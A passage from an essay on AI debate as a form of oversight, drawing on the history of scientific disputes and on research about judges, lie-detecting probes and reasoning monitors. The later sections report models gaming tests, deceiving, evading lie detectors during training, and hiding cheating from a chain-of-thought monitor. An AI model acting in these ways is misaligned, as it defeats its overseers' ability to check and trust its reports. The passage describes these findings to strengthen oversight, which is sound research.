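In 1956 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the evidence and found that nobody had tested parity in the weak interactions, which include the radioactive emission of electrons. As with the hot hand, people hadn't checked the assumption because they were sure of it.

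Chien-Shiung Wu, an expert on beta decay at Columbia University, realised that she could test parity with radioactive cobalt, whose nuclei spin and emit electrons. A mirror beside a spinning nucleus reverses the direction of spin but leaves up and down alone. If more electrons come out at one end of the axis than the other, the mirror image shows a process that doesn't occur in nature. So Wu needed to line up the nuclei, count the electrons coming out in one direction, reverse the nuclei and count again. If parity held, the two counts would be equal. In *The Discovery of the Parity Violation in Weak Interactions*, Wu (2008) recalled thinking the test worthwhile either way, since equal counts would at least set a limit on how far parity could fail.

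The nuclei stay aligned only at about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero, so Wu needed a laboratory that could reach that temperature. On 4 June 1956 she telephoned Ernest Ambler at the US National Bureau of Standards, who agreed to help. Preparing the apparatus took about six months. At first the thin layer of cobalt lost its alignment within seconds, so Wu spent three weeks with a chemist and a student growing large crystals to shield it from heat. The team hollowed out the crystals with a dentist's drill.

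The next run showed a clear difference between the counts, but it was an artefact. A real difference would have disappeared when the sample warmed up and the nuclei lost their alignment, and this one didn't. When the team opened the apparatus, they found that the crystal shield had collapsed. They could recognise the false result, even though it was the kind they were looking for, because they knew beforehand how a real effect would behave.

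With a repaired shield they found that more electrons came out opposite to the spin. The news broke on 16 January 1957. NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics*, a history by Ralph Hudson, who worked on the experiment, says that general opinion changed overnight. Some of Wu's colleagues at Columbia, including Richard Garwin and Leon Lederman, designed a different experiment at the university's particle accelerator and confirmed the effect within a day or two. The theorist Wolfgang Pauli still called the news "total nonsense" and demanded that somebody repeat the experiment, but the resistance didn't last long.

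The dispute was settled quickly for several reasons. The old law predicted exactly equal counts, so any real difference refuted it, and the difference was as large as it could be. Physicists already trusted the cooling method and the electron counters. Others could also look for the effect with different equipment, and a fault in the Washington apparatus, such as a collapsed crystal, could not have produced the result in New York.

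### The experimenters' regress

Richard Garwin later took part in a dispute that was much harder to settle. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. His detectors were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, with sensors that picked up tiny vibrations. He compared recordings from one in Maryland and another near Chicago, and found more simultaneous jolts than chance would produce. But for gravitational waves to cause those jolts, the galaxy would have had to be losing mass at an implausible rate. Garwin and several other groups built their own detectors and found nothing, and by the mid-1970s few physicists believed Weber.

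The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and found a circle in their reasoning, which he called the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). To find out whether gravitational waves of this strength reach the Earth, you need a good detector. But to know whether a detector is good, you have to know whether it gives the right result, which depends on whether the waves are there. Collins concluded that the experiments could not end the dispute on their own, and that the physicists' judgements of one another's competence helped to close it.

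Experimenters usually escape such a circle by calibrating the apparatus with a signal they already understand. Joseph Weber's critics did this with electrical pulses, and found that their method of analysing the recordings detected the pulses better than his did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape from the pulses, and that his method might detect them better.

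Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, answered Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He argued that the critics had good reasons to reject Joseph Weber's claim that didn't depend on knowing whether the waves existed. They had tried Weber's own analysis on their data and still found nothing. Weber had reported simultaneous jolts in his detector and another group's, but the two recordings used different time zones, so the events were about four hours apart. A programming error had produced some of his other coincidences. Weber also appeared to have adjusted the threshold for counting a jolt after looking at the data, which makes accidental coincidences look more impressive.

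Franklin's account of how this dispute ended is more convincing than Collins's. An analysis that finds simultaneous events in recordings made four hours apart is unreliable, whatever anyone believes about gravity. Collins is right that calibration requires judging similarity, in this case whether an electrical pulse is enough like a gravitational wave. A judge of an AI debate could check the time zones in a few minutes with a quotation and a subtraction, but could do very little to assess an argument about the shape of pulses.

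### Agreeing on the test first

An experiment can decide a dispute if the rival answers predict different results, both sides accept the apparatus before they see the outcome, and the outcome is hard to explain away. Joseph Weber's critics roughly agreed with him on what a detector should look like, but not on how to prove that one worked. Physicists trusted Wu's methods in advance, and the effect she measured disappeared when it should have.

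A debate can't produce the result, but it can do much of the work of creating these conditions. The honest debater has to find a point where the two answers predict different observations. This is mostly reasoning, which a judge can follow if the steps are short. In the DNA case, the judge has to accept that conservative copying leaves the original molecule intact and that an intact original still contains heavy nitrogen, and the heavy band follows. The debaters can also be made to fix their positions. A protocol for this might run as follows:

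1. Each debater proposes a test and says what each of the two answers predicts.
2. Each debater accepts the prediction for its own answer or replaces it, with reasons.
3. The debaters list the assumptions behind the test, such as that each band consists of single molecules, and state how likely each is to fail.
4. They agree on a control, a run whose correct result they already know.
5. Somebody else runs the control and the test.
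6. The judge sees the result and the commitments, and a debater who blames an assumption can't claim a higher chance of failure than it stated in step 3.

Before the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers knew how far rival theories of gravity predicted starlight would bend.

A dishonest debater can reject every test, and the judge may not be able to tell its objections from an honest debater's objections to a bad test. It can also claim that its own answer predicts the same result as the opponent's, which makes the result worthless as evidence. The judge can catch this in the DNA case, but probably not when deriving the prediction from the answer takes several pages of theory.

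The dishonest debater might also propose a test that is too weak. Suppose a small trial would detect the benefit of a working drug only one time in five, and would wrongly show a benefit from a useless drug one time in twenty. A negative result is then 95 / 80, or about 1.2, times as probable if the drug is useless as if it works, which is almost no evidence against the drug. But a judge who hears that both sides agreed to the test and the drug failed it may think the question is settled, so the honest debater has to make this calculation before agreeing.

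### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists sometimes bind themselves in this way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the practice as adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what results would count against them. One ambitious example tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when a network involving the front of the brain broadcasts it to other regions. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is the way a system's parts work together as a whole, and its supporters expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain.

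Supporters of the two theories began working out conflicting predictions in 2018. The Cogitate Consortium registered the predictions publicly, and researchers who supported neither theory ran the study. They showed faces, objects and letters to 256 people for up to a second and a half and recorded their brain activity in three ways. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized as long as the image was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

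The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025, which contradicted some predictions of each theory. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image, but the lasting synchrony was missing. The front of the brain carried information about some, but not all, of what the participants saw, and the burst at the end was mostly absent.

The argument continued anyway. In September 2023, after the consortium had presented its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Among other complaints, they said that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central ideas. Supporters of both theories kept defending them. This is Duhem's problem again, because neither theory by itself implies what a brain scanner should record. Supporters had to add assumptions to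 get a prediction, and they could blame those assumptions when a prediction failed.

The collaboration was still useful because both sides had publicly committed to predictions that failed. But it took about seven years even with willing participants, and a debater in an AI debate may be unwilling. The outcome also suggests letting the judge report that neither answer passed the test.

### Who runs the test, and how long it takes

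If the dispute is about software or data, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) can now do much of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two machine-learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

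Two projects can't show how often this happens, but in these two the agents could build and run experiments without producing an answer that experts would accept, and a lay judge would have had no obvious way to notice. The agent's task is easier in a debate if the two sides have already agreed on the test, because it only has to carry the test out. The debaters can also check its code line by line.

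Physical experiments need machines or people to handle materials. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, reported that its robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the X-ray measurements argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, and that many of the supposed successes were probably already known compounds. As with the DNA bands, the dispute was about what the samples were. Before a developer used such a laboratory for a debate, both sides would need to agree on how it identifies its products.

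Some experiments take months because they can go no faster than the people or living things involved. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people to test whether language models help beginners do practical laboratory biology. They published the results in February 2026. Only 5.2% of the people with access to language models completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or harm. By the time the results came out, developers had replaced the mid-2025 models it tested.

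A result that takes eight months comes too late for an hour-long debate, and a developer could run such a test for only a small sample of disputes. But much of the time goes into preparation. Wu needed six months to build an apparatus that then gave an answer in a few runs, and Meselson and Stahl's centrifugation took less than a day. A new test of the same kind may be quick if a suitable laboratory and a calibrated method already exist, so debaters would do well to look for a test that uses them.

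Whoever runs the test must have no stake in the result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help, reported in June 2026 on how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. METR was an outside organisation looking for cheating, whereas a debater that runs its own experiment has a reason to cheat.

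Even occasional cheating makes a test much weaker evidence. Suppose a fair test supports a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 19. If a debater defending a false claim runs the test and can turn 30% of the unfavourable results into favourable ones without detection, the test supports the false claim 33.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.8, and a favourable result raises the probability of a one-in-twenty claim to only 13%, instead of 50%. The debater may not need to falsify anything. If it can repeat a fair test in private and report only the best run, 14 attempts give it a better than even chance of at least one favourable result for a false claim.

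The protocol can prevent this second trick by fixing the number of runs beforehand and recording all of them. To guard against tampering, a third party that isn't a copy of the debaters' model can run the experiment, since a copy may have learned the same habits. The developer can also mix in hidden controls, which are samples that should give a negative result, without telling the agent which they are. An agent that falsifies 30% of negative results would falsify at least one of ten such samples about 97% of the time. This works only if the agent can't recognise the controls, because otherwise it can report those honestly and falsify the rest.

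## New instruments

Debaters can agree on an experiment only if some existing apparatus could tell their answers apart. For most of the nineteenth century, astronomers had no such apparatus for the spiral nebulae, faint swirls of light that might have been clouds near the Milky Way or separate galaxies far beyond it. Even so, in 1890 the astronomy writer Agnes Clerke declared that "no competent thinker" took the nebulae for galaxies like our own, as Science News' *A century ago, astronomy’s Great Debate foreshadowed today’s view of the universe* recounts.

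### Shapley against Curtis

On 26 April 1920 two astronomers from California argued the matter before the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, speaking for 40 minutes each. Harlow Shapley of Mount Wilson Observatory thought the spirals were probably not made of stars, while Heber Curtis of Lick Observatory thought they were galaxies.

The evening itself was a poor contest. Hoskin's *The 'Great Debate'* (1976) reconstructed the evening from letters and notes. Shapley hoped to become director of Harvard's observatory and feared Curtis, who was an experienced speaker. Shapley read out a popular lecture that defined a light-year only after more than six pages, while Curtis showed many slides of technical argument. The serious exchange came in the papers they published in 1921, which are in NASA's *NRC Transcripts of the 'Great Debate'*.

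Curtis's best evidence was the novae, stars that suddenly flare up and then fade. Astronomers had found sixteen in the Andromeda nebula, and at their peak they looked about 12 magnitudes fainter than novae in the Milky Way, a factor of about 63,000 in brightness. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so if the two groups were alike, Andromeda's novae were about 250 times farther away. Curtis put the nebula at roughly 500,000 light-years, far outside the Milky Way, which he thought was 30,000 light-years across.

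Shapley had suggested that a nova happens when a moving nebula runs into an ordinary star. Curtis counted the stars around Andromeda and calculated that such a collision should occur about once every 520 years, but the sixteen novae had appeared within a few decades. A judge could follow this argument, but it refuted only Shapley's explanation of novae.

Shapley could reply that a nova seen in Andromeda in 1885 had been far brighter than the other novae there. At the distance Curtis needed, it would have outshone millions of suns, which seemed absurd. Curtis answered that novae might come in two classes. This looked like an excuse at the time, but he was right, because the 1885 star was a supernova.

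The most damaging evidence against Curtis came from Adriaan van Maanen, a respected observer at Mount Wilson. He compared photographs of the same spirals taken years apart and reported that the spirals were visibly rotating. A spiral as wide as Shapley's Milky Way, 300,000 light-years, would have to be some 34 million light-years away to cover half a degree of sky. At that distance, a shift of a hundredth of an arcsecond a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) would mean a speed of about 1.7 light-years a year, which is impossible because nothing moves faster than light. So either the spirals were small and close or van Maanen was wrong.

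Curtis said van Maanen was wrong, but he couldn't say where the mistake lay. He objected that the photographs were less than 25 years apart and that the points van Maanen had measured were too hazy. But he accepted that astronomers would have to abandon the idea of separate galaxies if different observers agreed over the next quarter-century on yearly motions of a hundredth of an arcsecond or more.

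A few years later the Swedish astronomer Knut Lundmark measured van Maanen's plates again and found no rotation. Trimble (1995), in *The 1920 Shapley-Curtis Discussion*, writes that the plates and the equipment were fine and that nobody has ever been quite sure what van Maanen did wrong. Random errors would have given random directions, but according to the American Institute of Physics, he found all seven of his spirals turning in the same direction. His expectations apparently biased his measurements.

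A mistake like this can reverse a reasonable verdict. Suppose a judge gave odds of 3 to 1 that the spirals were separate galaxies, and thought van Maanen's result ten times as probable if they were close. The odds would drop to 3 to 10, or a 23% chance. After Lundmark's measurements, the odds should have returned most of the way to 3 to 1, but no argument available in 1920 could have justified that change.

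### Hubble's variable stars

Mount Wilson's 100-inch telescope, which settled the question, was already working when Shapley and Curtis spoke. On the night of 5–6 October 1923 Edwin Hubble used it to photograph Andromeda for 45 minutes. He marked three faint stars on the plate with an N for nova. According to Carnegie Science, which keeps the plate, he later crossed out one N and wrote "VAR!" beside it, because the star was a Cepheid variable.

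A Cepheid brightens and fades in a regular cycle, and the longer the cycle, the more light the star gives off. An astronomer can therefore time the cycle to find the star's true brightness, then compare that with its apparent brightness to get the distance. Hubble reported in *A Spiral Nebula as a Stellar System, Messier 31* (1929) that his first two Cepheids had cycles of 20 and 31 days. By November 1924 he had found 36 Cepheids in two nebulae, which put both nebulae around a million light-years away, well outside even Shapley's Milky Way.

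Shapley conceded at once. When Hubble's letter arrived, he told his colleague Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin that it had destroyed his universe. He had little choice, since his own estimate of the Milky Way's size relied on Cepheids, which he had defended in 1920 against Curtis's doubts. A new observation is most persuasive when it uses a method the losing side has already defended. Hubble's distance was far too small, as Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away. The error didn't matter, because the distance only had to be greater than the size of the Milky Way.

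The historian Robert W. Smith argues in *Edwin Hubble and Cepheids* that evidence from novae had already largely established the existence of separate galaxies before Hubble settled the question. Many prominent astronomers favoured separate galaxies by late 1917. One of them was Shapley, who used novae that year to estimate that Andromeda was about a million light-years away. His work on the Milky Way and van Maanen's measurements later changed his mind. On this account, the 1920 debate took place during a temporary retreat from the right answer, caused partly by van Maanen's measurements, which were wrong.

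Neither side won the dispute about the Milky Way's size. Shapley put the Sun some 60,000 light-years from the centre and Curtis about 10,000, and the modern figure is about 27,000. Neither had allowed for dust between the stars, which Robert Trumpler showed in 1930 to be important. Trimble goes through 14 points of disagreement and finds that each man tended to be right when he used data he had collected himself and wrong when he used other people's.

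### Gaps too small to see

The anatomists Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal disagreed for decades about what they saw through the same kind of microscope. In 1873 Golgi published a silver stain that blackened a few nerve cells completely and left the rest clear. He thought nerve fibres merged into one continuous network. Cajal improved the stain, used it on the brains of young animals, and argued from 1888 onwards that every nerve cell is separate and only touches its neighbours. They shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack Cajal's view.

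The gap between two nerve cells is typically about 20 millionths of a millimetre wide. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer than about 200 millionths, so better drawings or arguments could not have shown the gap. Most anatomists came to side with Cajal anyway, on indirect evidence such as the way damage to one cell often stops at its boundary. In the mid-1950s, after Cajal and Golgi had both died, electron microscopes showed two complete membranes with a space between them.

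The result has exceptions. Some nerve cells are joined by tiny channels, and in 2023 researchers reported that part of the nervous system of a comb jelly, a simple sea animal, is a continuous network of the kind Golgi imagined. A judge asked whether nerve cells are separate should still answer yes, but a debater could make the question seem open by truthfully citing the comb jelly finding.

### Trusting the instrument

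In 1610 Galileo announced that his telescope showed four moons circling Jupiter. When he demonstrated it in Bologna that April, several scholars couldn't make out the moons. Martin Horky, who was there, complained that the telescope worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky, showing some single stars as double.

This objection was reasonable, because early lenses did produce false images. Galileo's supporters could point a telescope at a distant building, read an inscription and then walk over to check it, but they couldn't check Jupiter's moons this way. Better evidence came when other people saw the same moons through other telescopes. Johannes Kepler saw them within months, and the Jesuit astronomers in Rome, who had no reason to favour Galileo, soon confirmed them too. The moons also kept regular periods, which a flaw in a lens would not produce.

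A judge can check a new instrument by using it on something whose right answer is already known, and by having someone with no stake in the result repeat the reading. Van Maanen's measurements failed the second check as soon as Lundmark tried it. Until then, a debater could have supported them by citing a real photograph, a good machine and an expert.

### When nobody has looked

If nobody has made the observation that would settle a dispute, arguments cannot replace it, and the right verdict is "not yet known", perhaps with a probability attached. Shapley and Curtis both came close to saying so in 1920. Shapley told his audience that it would be unwise to take a very definite view of the spirals just then, and Curtis wrote that many people would rightly suspend judgement until more evidence arrived.

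A debater who answers that a question can't be resolved within the debate still has to defend that answer against an opponent. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game too long to finish in a 100-move debate. Alice says the game can't be resolved in time and then plays to delay, while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within the 100 moves, he has shown that Alice was wrong.

For a missing observation, the equivalent challenge is to produce it. Alice names the observation that would decide the question and says nobody has made it. Bob wins if he shows the judge a genuine record of one. This is fair when the records are public, but either side can still win wrongly. In 1925 a dishonest Alice could have dismissed Hubble's Cepheids by questioning whether such stars can be used to measure distance, as Curtis had done sincerely. In 1920 Bob could have produced van Maanen's measurements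 of rotation in spiral nebulae, which were later found to be mistaken.

Developers may also miss cases in which both debaters should have pleaded ignorance and neither did, though they will notice if debaters plead ignorance so often that the debates are useless.

### A window for the judge

Often, however, the deciding fact exists and the judge just can't see it. The protocol can then act like a telescope and let the judge look directly at a small part of the world, as the digit game did by showing the judge a few genuine pixels.

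Before each move, the debaters in that game tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them, so the liar could look for the pixels that would fool the judge. Much of the honest side's advantage came from making the liar name its false digit at the start. With four pixels, the honest program won 85.2% of games under that rule and 59.7% when the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge gave any wrong answer. Moving second also helped the honest program. In the six-pixel game where the liar didn't have to name a digit, the honest program won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

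Irving and colleagues expected the same device to work on things far too big for a judge to inspect, such as a telescope image of ten billion pixels or the whole internet. Debaters would uncover one region of the image or one passage of a web page. For text, researchers have done this with verified quotations. The debaters can read a story of several thousand words and the judge can't, and the two sides argue about a question on the story. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes how the check works:

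1. The debater puts each quotation between special tags.
2. A simple program looks for exactly those words in the story.
3. If it finds them, it marks the quotation as verified. If not, it marks it as unverified, even if the debater only made a small copying error.
4. The judge's instructions are to trust only the verified quotations.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried this with people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They hired competitive debaters from New York University, and the judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The researchers traced 46% of the mistakes in debates to errors by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid.

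In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Model judges were right 76% of the time, against 48%. An accuracy of 88% gives a verdict a likelihood ratio of about 7, so a verdict for the one-in-twenty claim would raise its probability to 28%.

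Judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, which is what developers need if they train debaters to win. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, reviewed this work and noted a flaw in the comparison with consultancy. Stronger persuaders made the model judge less accurate in consultancy, but that judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it was unusually easy to exploit. He and his colleagues then trained a better-calibrated judge, and its verdicts still became more accurate with stronger debaters.

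The Anthropic experiments with Claude 2, a model from 2023, had more modest results. After training, the judge was right 77.7% of the time on new questions, compared with 67.0% for a judge trained without debates. Accuracy fell sharply when one debater was stronger than the other. Models have improved a lot since then, but the gain still came from a window built into the task.

The more recent *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compares protocols in a setting where the debaters have tools the judge can't use, instead of a text the judge can't see. It scores each protocol by how much better a debater does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood, and not only by how often the judge is right, since an able judge would be right under almost any protocol. This measure is closer to what training requires, because a debater learns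 from that difference.

When debaters have unequal tools, the judge again has to rely on a debater's report of the result, so the protocol has to show the judge the tool's own log. Even then, a debater can mislead by choosing what to calculate, just as a liar can choose which sentences to quote. The opponent can easily answer a misleading quotation by quoting the next sentence, which may show that the narrator was joking.

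Verified quotations have a more serious weakness in debates about science. When a debate is about a story, the facts in question are in the text. A scientific paper only reports on the facts, so checking a quotation from it shows only that somebody wrote those words. Every sentence van Maanen published about rotating spirals would have passed this check, although his measurements were wrong. The judge would get much better evidence from a protocol that shows the original photographs and pays a second person to measure them without knowing the first result.

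### Looking inside the debaters

A judge might instead examine the debaters themselves. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, from which researchers can sometimes tell what the network represents at a given moment. In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's activations from earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The judge would not see the activations, so an honest debater that discovered a lie would still have to prove it. The dishonest debater would also learn where its opponent was unsure, which could help it choose where to attack.

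The judge could take its own reading with a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

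Taken at face value, that is a likelihood ratio of at least 95, more than any debate has achieved. But the false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary conversations, and it may be higher for an honest debater who spends its turns describing an opponent's lie. If the probe gave a false alarm on 20% of such speeches, the ratio would fall to about 5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the probes promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

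Readings from inside a model can reveal what its answers don't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams had several kinds of access at once, so the result doesn't show that activations alone would have been enough. They were also skilled researchers with days to work. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that a layperson could use, a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. A judge using it would have to trust its answers, much as Horky's contemporaries had to trust a lens.

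Rewarding debaters for passing the probe may make them honest, or may teach them to lie in ways the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found both outcomes in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In some training runs, the model evaded the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The model became honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when training kept the model close to its original behaviour. The detector therefore has to be good before training begins, and developers can't assume that it will stay accurate.

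The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer is easier to read because it is mostly in plain language. Baker and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

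Reasoning can also be incomplete without any such pressure. Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evidently used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, so a protocol that depends on reading a debater's reasoning may work less well with the most capable debaters.

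Developers can calibrate these instruments on cases with known answers, as Galileo's contemporaries calibrated theirs. They can instruct a debater to defend a claim it knows to be false, check whether the probe or the monitor detects the lie, and repeat the test after each round of training. This measures only how well the instrument detects lies. A debater that has learned an error from its training data will defend the error without lying. Van Maanen believed in the rotations he reported, and Shapley believed van Maanen, so even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged either of them.

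## Successful predictions

A debater that sincerely believes something false will pass a lie detector, but the belief will lead it to expect the wrong results. If the protocol requires debaters to record their predictions before they can know the outcome, a false belief can show up as a failed prediction. For centuries, scientists have admired theories that pass this kind of test, though historians disagree about how many people such successes persuaded.

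### A bright spot in a shadow

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris with a theory that light is a wave. One of the judges, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light was a stream of particles, and he searched Fresnel's equations for an absurd consequence. He found that they predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow cast by a small round disc in front of a point of light. Every point on the disc's rim is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves that bend round the rim arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Particles travelling in straight lines would leave the centre dark.

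François Arago, another of the judges, tried it and saw the spot, and Fresnel won the prize in 1819. It was a very good test because Fresnel couldn't have adjusted his theory to fit a spot he had never heard of, and the man who worked out the prediction expected it to fail.

In the popular story, the Academy's members then adopted the wave theory. The Académie des sciences itself reports that some historians think this story is embellished and that the conversion was far smaller. The philosopher John Worrall found that scientists at the time paid much more attention to how well Fresnel explained the fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge, which physicists already knew about, than to his theory's new prediction. Ronald Giere had taken the opposite view a few years earlier. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, think that repeated reinterpretation of such cases has made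 it hard to say whether scientists gave predictions special credit.

The spot also didn't confirm everything Fresnel believed. He thought that light waves travel through an elastic ether, which doesn't exist. Leconte (2004), in *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism*, argues that one can derive the spot from different parts of Fresnel's theory. A judge who hears only that a prediction succeeded therefore can't tell which of a debater's claims it supports.

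### Mendeleev's missing elements

In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight, so that similar elements recurred at regular intervals. Where the pattern implied an undiscovered element, he put a question mark and an estimated weight. His estimates of 68, 45 and 70 were close to the weights of gallium (69.7), scandium (45.0) and germanium (72.6), which chemists discovered in 1875, 1879 and 1886.

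The historian Stephen Brush, who had studied several celebrated predictions, wrote in 1996 that Mendeleev's periodic table was the first case he had found in which scientists gave substantial weight to evidence because someone had predicted it. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, disagree. In 1882, after two of the predicted elements had been discovered, the Royal Society in London gave its Davy Medal jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, whose table was essentially identical but who had predicted no new elements. The citation praises the regularities among known elements and doesn't mention any new ones. Scerri and Worrall also point out that the discoverer of gallium knew nothing of Mendeleev's prediction. He could have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published his table, and they see no reason why it would then have been weaker evidence for the table.

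They are probably right about the logic, but at least one chemist, William Crookes, did treat the predictions as tests. In 1877 he wrote that chemists should await the discovery of the element now called germanium "with anxious interest" because of what it would show about the theory.

Mendeleev also made many predictions that failed. One historian lists nine elements that Mendeleev predicted later, of which five exist and four don't. In 1904 he called it impossible to deny that there were elements lighter than hydrogen, and calculated an atomic weight of 0.17 for one of them. He expected gallium's melting point to be between those of aluminium and indium, but it melts at about 30 °C, well below both. People remember his three successful predictions because they succeeded, so a debate protocol has to fix the whole list of predictions beforehand and count every one.

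### Starlight near the Sun

Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice as much as Newton's theory of gravity suggests. Einstein had predicted the smaller figure before he completed the theory in 1915. Bad weather and the First World War prevented astronomers from testing that figure and finding it wrong before he corrected it.

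Astronomers could see stars so close to the Sun only during a total eclipse. In May 1919 British expeditions photographed one from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. Each expedition obtained a result that supported Einstein. A third result, from another instrument at Sobral, seemed to refute him, but the astronomers discarded it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror.

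The announcement of the 1919 eclipse results made Einstein the most famous scientist in the world. *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (Brush, 1999) examined what physicists wrote about relativity for one another. In the first few years, most gave equal weight to the bending of light and to a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about since 1859 and which Newton's theory couldn't explain. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist who explicitly gave extra credit for prediction. Experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as the stronger evidence, partly because astronomers could measure it more accurately.

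Brush argues that successfully predicting something new can be weaker evidence for a theory than explaining an old puzzle. Before Einstein, theorists had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's orbit and had managed it only with implausible assumptions. Nobody had spent much time on light bending, so a better explanation might still turn up. Einstein's supporters needed about ten years before they could plausibly say that no other theory gave the right amount of bending. A debater who announces a startling success in its final turn creates the same problem, because the opponent has no time to find another explanation.

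Knowing the prediction can also influence whoever makes the measurement. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's point that when a theorist predicts a result before it is measured, the experimenter knows the prediction. The astronomer Heber Curtis, for example, disliked relativity. One of his plates from a 1918 eclipse agreed very well with Einstein's prediction, but he averaged it with another that showed no bending of light and concluded that Einstein was wrong. Whoever measures the results for a debate should not know what the debaters predicted.

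### Predicting against explaining afterwards

Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from explaining one already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) begins with William Whewell, who held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes thought that somebody who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it, and that those reasons, not the timing, make it more credible.

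*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) uses a thought experiment to make the best case for giving successful predictions extra weight. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same sequence of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. You would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method, even if you thought beforehand that this was very unlikely, whereas the first person has given no sign of having one.

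But fitting a hypothesis to known data isn't always a fault. Mayo's example is a class's average exam score. You calculate it from the scores, so it is bound to fit them, but it is still right. To judge a hypothesis, she asks how likely it would have been to pass the test if it were false.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), explain most of the disagreement. Real data contain random errors. A theorist who has enough freedom to adjust a theory can make it fit the errors as well as the pattern, which is called overfitting, and the theory will then predict new data badly. They use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who estimated how well a model will predict new data as

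ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Suppose Annie sees all the data and fits a model with ten adjustable quantities, for which the logarithm is −40. Penny uses only two, and gets −45. Annie's model fits better, but its score is −50 and Penny's is −47, so we should expect Penny's to predict better.

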